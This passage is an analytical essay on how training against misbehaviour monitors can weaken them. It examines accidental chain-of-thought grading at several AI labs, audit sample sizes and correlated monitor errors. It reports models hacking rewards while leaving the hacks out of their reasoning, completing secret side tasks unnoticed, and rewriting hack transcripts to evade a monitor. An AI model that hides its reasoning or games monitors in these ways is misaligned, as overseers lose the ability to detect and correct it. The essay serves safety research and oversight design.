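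The share of hacks that the reasoning mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%. That explains only part of the fall in vocabulary, which on its own would have looked like a great success. The rest must mean that the model hacked less, or used fewer or milder words for the hacks it still mentioned. If the rest came entirely from less hacking, the total number of hacks fell by about 45%. Even then, for every 100 hacks at the start, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 20. A monitor that depends on the model mentioning its hacks would probably have missed more cheating after this training than before, much as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

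### Eight percent of Claude's training

Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports an error that let reward code read a production model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

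Anthropic doesn't know how much the accidental training changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, the company replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model doesn't hide a code in its wording, at least in maths. But it is little evidence that the model doesn't leave awkward facts out of its reasoning, because a model that had learned to do so would also pass.

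Another test, SHADE-Arena, is more relevant to this concern because it gives a model a secret side task to complete alongside its ordinary one without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. On a second test of this kind, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

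It's hard to say the error caused the rise to 3.8%, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and Mythos Preview is more capable in general. Separating the causes would require comparing Mythos Preview with a version trained without the error, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

The 8% figure is an upper limit on the share of episodes with direct pressure on the reasoning, because a grader can receive the reasoning without using it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward with or without the reasoning, but a preference model might mark an answer down because the reasoning before it sounded suspicious. It would help to know how often the reasoning changed the reward. The figure also doesn't measure how strong the pressure was.

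*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes testing for accidental training on reasoning by changing only the reasoning in random episodes and seeing whether the reward changes. It also argues that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code, and knew to look for reasoning, would probably have caught the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is about 1 in 4,000.

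Smaller errors are much harder to find. An earlier, separate mistake exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, and checking 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. The affected samples were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks even a small number could plausibly have affected behaviour.

### How much did OpenAI's grader depend on the reasoning?

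OpenAI's incident involved a smaller share of episodes but led to a much more careful investigation, which Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses. OpenAI scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect training on reasoning. OpenAI found that some graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

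OpenAI looked for harm by comparing the scores of graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which reflects how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning. The score comes from tests by Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and it stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

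Redwood mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm is unlikely. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern news of the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that the effect could be too small for these tests to detect but large enough to matter over a very long training run.

The comparison of graders gives only an upper bound on how much the reasoning swayed them. A grader with access to the reasoning agreed with one without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood thinks those two might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. Against that background, OpenAI could easily have missed an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. To be cautious, Redwood assumes that each such disagreement flips the score from the highest possible to the lowest. The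 bound is then

1.5% × 1% = 0.015%

of all episodes, or 1.5 in 10,000. The review points out that OpenAI could tighten this by publishing the average difference between the two graders' scores, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

### A tiny share of a very large run

Even 0.015% of a frontier training run may be a lot of training. The size of OpenAI's run is commercially sensitive, but Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make the bound 1.5 billion tokens. If an episode averages 10,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), that is 150,000 episodes in which the reasoning determined the reward. Cundy and Gleave also used 150,000 answers to train models that lied without being caught by a weak detector.

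Redwood also describes how both of OpenAI's checks could miss harm. Suppose the model's reasoning mentions that it has power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goals. Its reasoning is otherwise the same, so the monitorability score doesn't change.

The share of episodes in this scenario is 1.5% × 0.1%, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review's figure of 1.5 in 10,000 is ten times too high and corresponds to the 1% bound.) On the same assumptions about the size of the run, the corrected share still comes to 15,000 episodes. In the experiment that penalized Qwen3-4B for its explanations, 10,000 episodes, counting both penalized and unpenalized attempts, were enough to make the reasoning less open.

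Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things at around 3%. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. If it did happen, a reasoning monitor would probably still catch the model trying to do something harmful, because the model would still reason openly about the action. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

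### Does weak pressure add up?

For these conversions, Redwood assumes in its last footnote that if the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward is 1/10,000 of the total reward's standard deviation, training on *N* episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on *N*/10,000 episodes in which the reasoning accounts for all the variation in reward. Under this assumption, halving the strength of the pressure and doubling the number of episodes would leave the effect unchanged.

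The simplest form of reinforcement learning predicts this when the learning rate is small, because each episode shifts the weights slightly in proportion to the reward, and these shifts add up. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, though the reviewer expects that teams that train frontier models know much more about it.

Even a signal this weak can outweigh the random effects of the rest of the reward. In the scenario above, a run of a billion episodes would contain a million that mention the goals, if the mentions are equally common throughout. Most of the reward in those episodes depends on the task, and in effect it pushes the mentions up or down at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so a million of them leave a net push of about 1,000. The grader's 15,000 pushes all go the same way, so if each push is about the same size, their combined effect is about 15 times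 as large.

The calculation changes if mentioning something also affects the task reward. The grader is applied to only 1.5% of episodes, so the average penalty for a mention is 1.5% of the full penalty. If writing it down raises the task reward by more than that, training will make it more common. This probably doesn't apply to idle remarks about power, but it could apply to plans for cheating, since a complicated hack is easier to carry out when the model works it out in writing. In that case, linear scaling would overstate the danger.

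The reasoning's influence on the raw score could also understate its effect on training, because standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread. If the answers to a question would otherwise have received equal rewards, a tiny difference caused by the reasoning becomes a full-strength training signal. A developer that rescales rewards this way can't assume that a weak influence on the raw score stays weak in training.

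OpenAI has more direct evidence from several experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models, yet the training wasn't enough to change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties but notes that others, including how often a model mentions misaligned goals, may change at different speeds. The experiments also cast some doubt on the illustration above, in which the grader would have scored 15 million episodes. Either the experiments were enormous, or the incident was much smaller than ten trillion tokens would imply. Redwood says it's unclear how much of the training the grading affected, so its estimate is better read as an upper bound.

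### Comparing the incidents

The pressure in each case depends on how many episodes exposed the reasoning and how much the reward changed because of it.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small run, not for release | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Exposure | A hacking penalty could read the reasoning | About 8% of episodes | 1.5% of episodes |
| Dependence of reward on reasoning | Probably strong | Unknown | Too weak to detect, perhaps up to 1% of scores |
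| Measure of harm | Hacks the reasoning didn't mention | Paraphrase and secret-task tests | Monitorability score |
| Comparison | Similar run without exposure | Earlier models, including one with the same error | Score during training, and a rerun of a related model |
| Result | Unmentioned hacks more than tripled as a share of hacks | Unclear | No clear loss |

The share of episodes affected is a poor guide to harm on its own. Anthropic's share was about five times OpenAI's, but the pressure could have been lower than OpenAI's if Anthropic's reward code mostly ignored the reasoning. If the reasoning decided 10% of the scores in Anthropic's affected episodes, the pressure would have been equivalent to 0.8% of all episodes, more than 50 times Redwood's upper bound for OpenAI. Google's penalty did obvious damage in a small run, probably because it targeted what the model had to hide.

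Repeated feedback also makes a signal easier to exploit. In a test of its own training monitor, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of known hacks to make them harder to detect. Anthropic would treat a hack as a severe issue if its detection rate fell below a certain threshold. No hacks fell below it when the model had one attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. The model was following instructions rather than learning through training, but the result fits the earlier evidence that the number of rounds matters.

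The companies also measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that the lack of standard methods makes independent comparisons between developers difficult. In this case, Anthropic could have had the same problem as Google without knowing it, because a model that mentions fewer of its hacks can still pass a paraphrase test.

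These incidents give a company only loose limits for setting an optimization budget. A direct penalty can do harm within a small run, and a weak influence on 1.5% of a large run can leave standard measures unchanged, but there is a very wide gap between those two cases.

### Losing monitorability without grading the reasoning

Keeping reasoning completely separate from reward wouldn't be enough to keep reasoning monitors reliable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of other parts of training at OpenAI. They used two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains when told to. A model that scores high on the first has less need to reveal what it is doing, and one that scores high on the second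 is better able to hide it.

Models did better without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting text. Lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so this cause is very hard to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of this relationship. Some changes in architecture also helped models reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

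The finding on reinforcement learning contrasts with an earlier study, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. The direction of the effect may depend on how the models are trained. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model in the grading incident, controlled its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

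The large increase came in later models. On somewhat shorter reasoning, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The accidental grading of GPT-5.4 Thinking is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although later models could have inherited something from it through their training data. Inc. Russia's article on the work by Wang and colleagues also reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor.

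GPT-6 Astra also shows how hard it has become to interpret a fall in flags. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may well have behaved better, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning is less monitorable, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

The example system could have this problem even if the company made no flag-triggered updates. Suppose the company moves its agent to a new base model that needs less written reasoning, and the monitor's true positive rate falls from 90% to 80%. If the agent still misbehaves in 1% of runs, the undetected misbehaviour rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

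Ordinary training can also put pressure on reasoning in less obvious ways. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main reason. He suspects that Claude doesn't strongly separate its thinking from its answers and sometimes thinks in the answer itself, so training the answers also trains the thinking. Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk. It also begins its models' training with reasoning from earlier Claude models, a line that goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

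A KL penalty may also put pressure on a model's reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to hack coding tasks despite being told not to. The model trained without a KL penalty described its hacking accurately in its reasoning, while the model trained with one gave reasoning that didn't match its actions. Two runs are limited evidence, and the researchers call the work preliminary. One possible explanation is that the reference model would rarely write that it was about to cheat, so the penalty discourages such statements. If so, a company that wants to limit KL divergence would do better to leave the reasoning out of the penalty, or to stop training when the measured divergence reaches a set cap.

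## Setting and checking a budget in a live system

Each company has to work out a budget for its own system, because the accidents at AI companies don't provide a number that another company could copy. It then has to check that undetected misbehaviour stays within bounds while the budget lasts.

### A worked estimate

The company behind the example system first chooses the highest undetected misbehaviour rate it would accept. The current rate is 0.1%, or 100 runs a day. Suppose the company would accept 0.2%. That may be reasonable if a typical missed run contains a skipped test that an engineer can fix later. If a missed run could delete a customer's data, the company would do better to block dangerous actions than to rely on training.

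The worst-case bound guarantees this only within 0.0004 nats of the reference model, which is too little for any useful update. To move the model further than that, the company needs evidence that its updates mostly change something other than undetected misbehaviour.

The company can run a pilot in which it makes ten updates without releasing the results to users. It runs the reference model and the updated agent on copies of real tasks, and people check 23,500 randomly chosen runs from each for misbehaviour that the monitor missed. At a rate of 0.1%, they should find about 24 cases in the reference model's runs. Suppose they find 24 in both sets.

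Equal counts don't prove that the rate stayed the same, because chance affects both. For counts *a* and *b*, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about

√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

which is 0.29 here. The company can be 95% confident that the logarithm of the true ratio is below 1.645 × 0.29, or about 0.475, so the rate grew by less than 61%. If the log-odds of undetected misbehaviour grow in a straight line, each update added at most 0.0475. Doubling the rate adds 0.69, which would take at least 14 updates. Even this reassuring result supports only four updates beyond the ten in the pilot.

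Suppose each of the ten pilot updates measured 0.02 nats and together they measured 2 nats, which means they all pushed the model in the same direction. The total then grows with the square of the number of updates, so 14 updates would reach 3.9 nats. The company can therefore set limits in its ledger of 0.02 nats per update, 3.9 nats in total and 14 updates, counting all training since the reference model.

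That total is about 10,000 times the worst-case figure. At that level the company has no useful theoretical guarantee, because the bound would allow undetected misbehaviour in about two thirds of runs. The budget assumes that later updates will resemble the pilot, but they may not if the agent finds a new trick at the twelfth update.

The company should therefore decide in advance which audit results would make it stop training. After the fourteenth update, it audits another 23,500 runs. Reviewers found 24 missed cases for the reference model. If they now find 40 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the company stops training and returns to the last version that passed an audit. If they find 31 to 39, the company can't be confident that the rate has risen, but it can't rule out a doubling, so it pauses training and checks more runs. If they find 24 again, the company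 repeats the same calculation and extends the budget to 20 updates.

### How auditing sets the pace

The figure of 23,500 comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is the number of runs to audit in each of two periods. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none. Auditing 23,500 runs in each period would therefore still miss one doubling in five.

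If checking a run takes ten minutes, 23,500 runs take about 3,900 hours. The example agent produces that many runs in under six hours, so the limit is the reviewers' time.

| Rise from 0.1% to | Runs audited in each period | Time for 20 reviewers, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | about 78,000 | 16 weeks |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 5 weeks |
| 0.3% | about 7,800 | 8 working days |
| 0.5% | about 2,900 | 3 working days |
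| 1% | about 1,100 | 1 working day |

The company has to audit the reference model only once. After the pilot, each five-week audit by a team of 20 allows another four to six updates, or roughly one a week. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, the company would ship 168 updates during a single audit, which is more than the 138 it took for evasive cheating to reach half of all runs in the earlier odds model.

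Auditing each small update separately doesn't solve this problem, because detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% would take about 1.6 million runs in each period. Comparing the model with the reference model after several updates takes far fewer runs.

Audits also become impractical for rare failures. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs once in a million runs, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 23.5 million runs, or 235 days of the agent's traffic. Reviewers can count only the misbehaviour they recognize, so an agent that learns to fool them will pass the audit.

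### What a held-out monitor saves

A held-out monitor, whose verdicts the company never uses in training or in choosing between models, can greatly reduce the number of runs that people have to check. It reads the runs that the training monitor passed, and people check only the ones it flags.

Suppose the held-out monitor catches half of the misbehaviour that the training monitor misses, and wrongly flags 0.5% of good runs. If undetected misbehaviour doubles, confirmed catches rise from 0.05% to 0.1% of runs. Detecting that rise takes about 47,000 runs in each period, or half a day of traffic, but people have to read only the flagged runs, which number about 260 at the starting rate. Reading them takes one person-week instead of nearly 100.

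This works only if the held-out monitor keeps catching half of the misbehaviour that the training monitor misses. Suppose the true rate of missed misbehaviour doubles, but training also teaches the agent tricks that fool both monitors. If the held-out monitor's hit rate drops from 50% to 25%, confirmed catches stay at 0.05% and the company sees no change. If the hit rate falls by only a third, confirmed catches rise by a third, and the company would need about 330,000 runs per period to notice. Drops of about this size are realistic, since Wong and colleagues found that evasion learned against one judge carried over to three others.

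The overlap between two monitors can be large even before training. Suppose each misses 10% of misbehaviour, and write ρ for the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With no correlation, both monitors miss 1% of cases, and the second catches 90% of what the first misses. A correlation of 0.37 raises the share that both miss to 4.3% and lowers the share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches to 57%.

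A correlation of that size is easy to get by accident. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same language model in the same way, but with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24. Choosing another model family didn't reliably help. In one set of cases where a panel's majority was wrong, removing a single cluster of similar judges corrected the majority 47% of the time.

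Better monitors may make more similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

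A more promising way to get independent errors is to give the monitors different evidence. In the payment-approval example from *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), three judges that read the same invoice email are effectively one monitor, because one forged email can fool them all. If each reads a different source, the forgery fools only the judge that reads it. For the coding agent, the training monitor might read what the agent writes, while the held-out check reruns the original tests on a clean copy of the code. A reassuring explanation can't affect the held-out check, though code written to recognize the tests still could.

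Random audits are still needed because only they can show whether the held-out monitor's hit rate has changed. Even a full audit gives only a rough estimate of that rate. If the held-out monitor catches 12 of the 24 missed cases, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The company could check held-out flags after every few updates and run the large random audit less often, but it would then be relying on each estimate of the hit rate for longer.

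### When a new monitor earns a new budget

Replacing the training monitor does not change the agent's weights, so the agent keeps any evasion it has learned. The replacement does change how much of the misbehaviour goes undetected, so a new budget should depend on how many of the old monitor's misses the new one catches.

Suppose an audit of 23,500 runs has found 47 missed cases, so the undetected rate has reached 0.2%. Assume the rate then grows as fast as the pilot allowed. If a new monitor catches 40 of the missed cases, the rate drops to about 0.03% and would take about 40 updates to return to 0.2%. If it catches only 10, the rate drops to 0.157% and would return to 0.2% after five updates.

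These figures are based on the growth rate measured with the old monitor. The agent may find the new monitor easier or harder to evade, so the company needs to run another pilot before relying on the figures. It also has to test the new monitor on cases that weren't used in training, because a monitor trained on all 47 misses might catch every one of them and still miss new variations. Training on 24 and testing on the other 23 is fairer, although 23 cases give only a rough estimate.

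Restarting the budget count from zero is unjustified if the company has only retrained the monitor on the same labels with a new seed, reworded its instructions, or lowered its threshold. A lower threshold makes the monitor flag more runs but doesn't change how it ranks them, so evasive runs with very low suspicion scores will still pass. A good benchmark score isn't enough either. Wong and colleagues tried four language-model judges that performed about equally well before training, and the more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

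The held-out monitor may be the best replacement available, since it has been catching what the old one missed. But using it in training also means it can no longer serve as an independent check, so the company should have another held-out monitor ready, with its hit rate already measured.

The company can adopt the current agent as the new reference model once a fresh audit has measured that agent's undetected rate under the new monitor. Changing the reference without this audit only hides the change that has already happened.

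### How medicine approves successive updates

Regulators of medical software have faced a similar problem, in which each update can look acceptable while the product slowly gets worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A new drug may win approval by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

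The same thing would happen to the example system if the company accepted any update that raised the undetected rate by no more than 10% over the previous version. Eight such updates could more than double the rate.

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies for software that classifies patients as having a condition or not. The policies judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition it correctly identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.

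A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version let both measures fall from about 79% to about 72%. A policy that required each proposal to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version kept both at about 78%, but it approved only about one update on average.

Comparing only with the original version worked nearly as well in that simulation but failed in another, where the proposals first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The original was so poor that almost any proposal beat it. Sensitivity and specificity ended at about 75%, compared with 80% under the policy that used all earlier versions. The company in the example should therefore compare each candidate with both the reference model and the best version it has approved. Otherwise it could reduce undetected misbehaviour to 0.05% and then let it rise back to 0.1% without breaking any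 rule.

The stricter policy also has a budget, but for mistaken approvals. In the simulations, the expected number of mistaken approvals in any window of 15 periods could be at most 0.2. Each test of a proposed update uses part of this allowance, and the policy gets it back when the test leaves the window. With an infinite window, the allowance runs out and approvals practically stop. A second policy gains allowance when it approves a version clearly better than the previous benchmark. An AI company could similarly extend its budget only after an audit shows improvement, since a long period without an alarm may just mean that the audits were too small.

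This caution slows good updates too. In a simulation with large, frequent improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75% under the strict policy and 79% under a policy that approved every update. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two error-controlling policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. One solution they suggest is a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

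The guarantees assume that patients and data sources stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, stresses this condition, but an AI company can't count on it because users keep bringing new tasks. Running the old and new versions on the same recent tasks makes them easier to compare. A harder problem is that a coding agent can learn to make its misbehaviour look fine to a reviewer, whereas medical software doesn't learn to make a patient's later diagnosis look wrong.

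Medical AI devices on the market are generally still locked rather than continuously updated, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on plans that let manufacturers specify future changes in advance, but *AEGIS* reports that even changes within an approved plan require controlled validation. The agency had authorized more than 1,500 medical AI devices by June 2026.

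### Should the budget be zero?

Some researchers think that no budget is safe, at least for monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay about the experiments by Baker and colleagues, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to see how the model produced it, because such training teaches the model to defeat those tools. Developers would then be unable to see the model's thinking when they most need to.

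On this view, a flag is more valuable as a measurement than as a training signal. Developers can use visible misbehaviour to learn which training methods cause problems, and perhaps to estimate how much hidden misbehaviour to expect. Removing the visible misbehaviour makes both harder. A developer that trains against its only good monitor also can't tell whether the training worked, though everyone involved will have reason to believe it did because the model's reasoning looks clean.

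Google's accidental training run illustrates the danger. According to the company's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common during the run, while hacking-related words became rarer in the reasoning. So less hacking probably doesn't explain why the words became rarer. If hacking itself rose by 26%, say from 100 hacks to 126, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

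Company policies lean towards a budget of zero for reasoning. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) says that the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use flags to fix its training environments, as OpenAI has done, so neither company's budget is zero if indirect pressure counts. According to a commentary on the report, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, such uses have not yet seriously weakened reasoning monitors, but indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring is getting harder.

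Opponents of a zero budget reply that some failures are frequent, individually minor and already well understood. Nearly all of the example agent's 900 correct flags a day may show the same few shortcuts, and the company learns very little from the nine-hundredth. Leaving the shortcuts in place harms users, and an agent that takes them is also less useful for safety research.

They can also point to Cundy and Gleave, who got mostly honest models by training against accurate lie detectors, and found that a strong KL penalty could keep models honest even when the detectors were weaker. Cundy and Gleave don't recommend this kind of training in general and say that optimizing against monitors seems unwise, but they study it because they expect companies to adopt it to save money. Even giving human raters an alarm based on a lie detector would put the detector's verdicts into the training data,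 so a company could use part of its optimization budget without meaning to.

Supporters of a zero budget can reasonably reply to the experimental evidence that a company with a live system may have none of the advantages Cundy and Gleave had. They had the correct label for every answer in their dataset and could count the lies that remained. They also started from a model already trained to be honest, and ran the detector on that original model's internal activity, so the new model couldn't evade it by changing its own.

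Random audits partly answer this objection, because they let a company count undetected misbehaviour without relying on the monitor. But they work only for failures that are common enough to appear in a sample and obvious enough for a reviewer to recognize, such as skipped tests. Scheming probably doesn't meet these conditions, and for scheming the company would also need reason to think that training improves the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by the factor *R* discussed earlier.

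How much a company could lose also depends on how much it relies on the monitor. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely heavily on readable reasoning, so preserving it was not a top priority there. A company whose safety case depends on reading its agent's reasoning could lose much more from the same training. The loss still matters for a company that relies on the monitor less, because it may need the monitor later, when other safeguards fail.

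For the example system, a small budget is defensible for penalizing common, low-harm shortcuts that a monitor detects in the agent's actions, if the company can afford the audits. The direct budget for its reasoning monitor should be zero, as should the budget for any failure too rare or too well hidden to audit. The company would still have to watch the reasoning for side effects, because penalizing a model's visible explanations has also made its reasoning less open.
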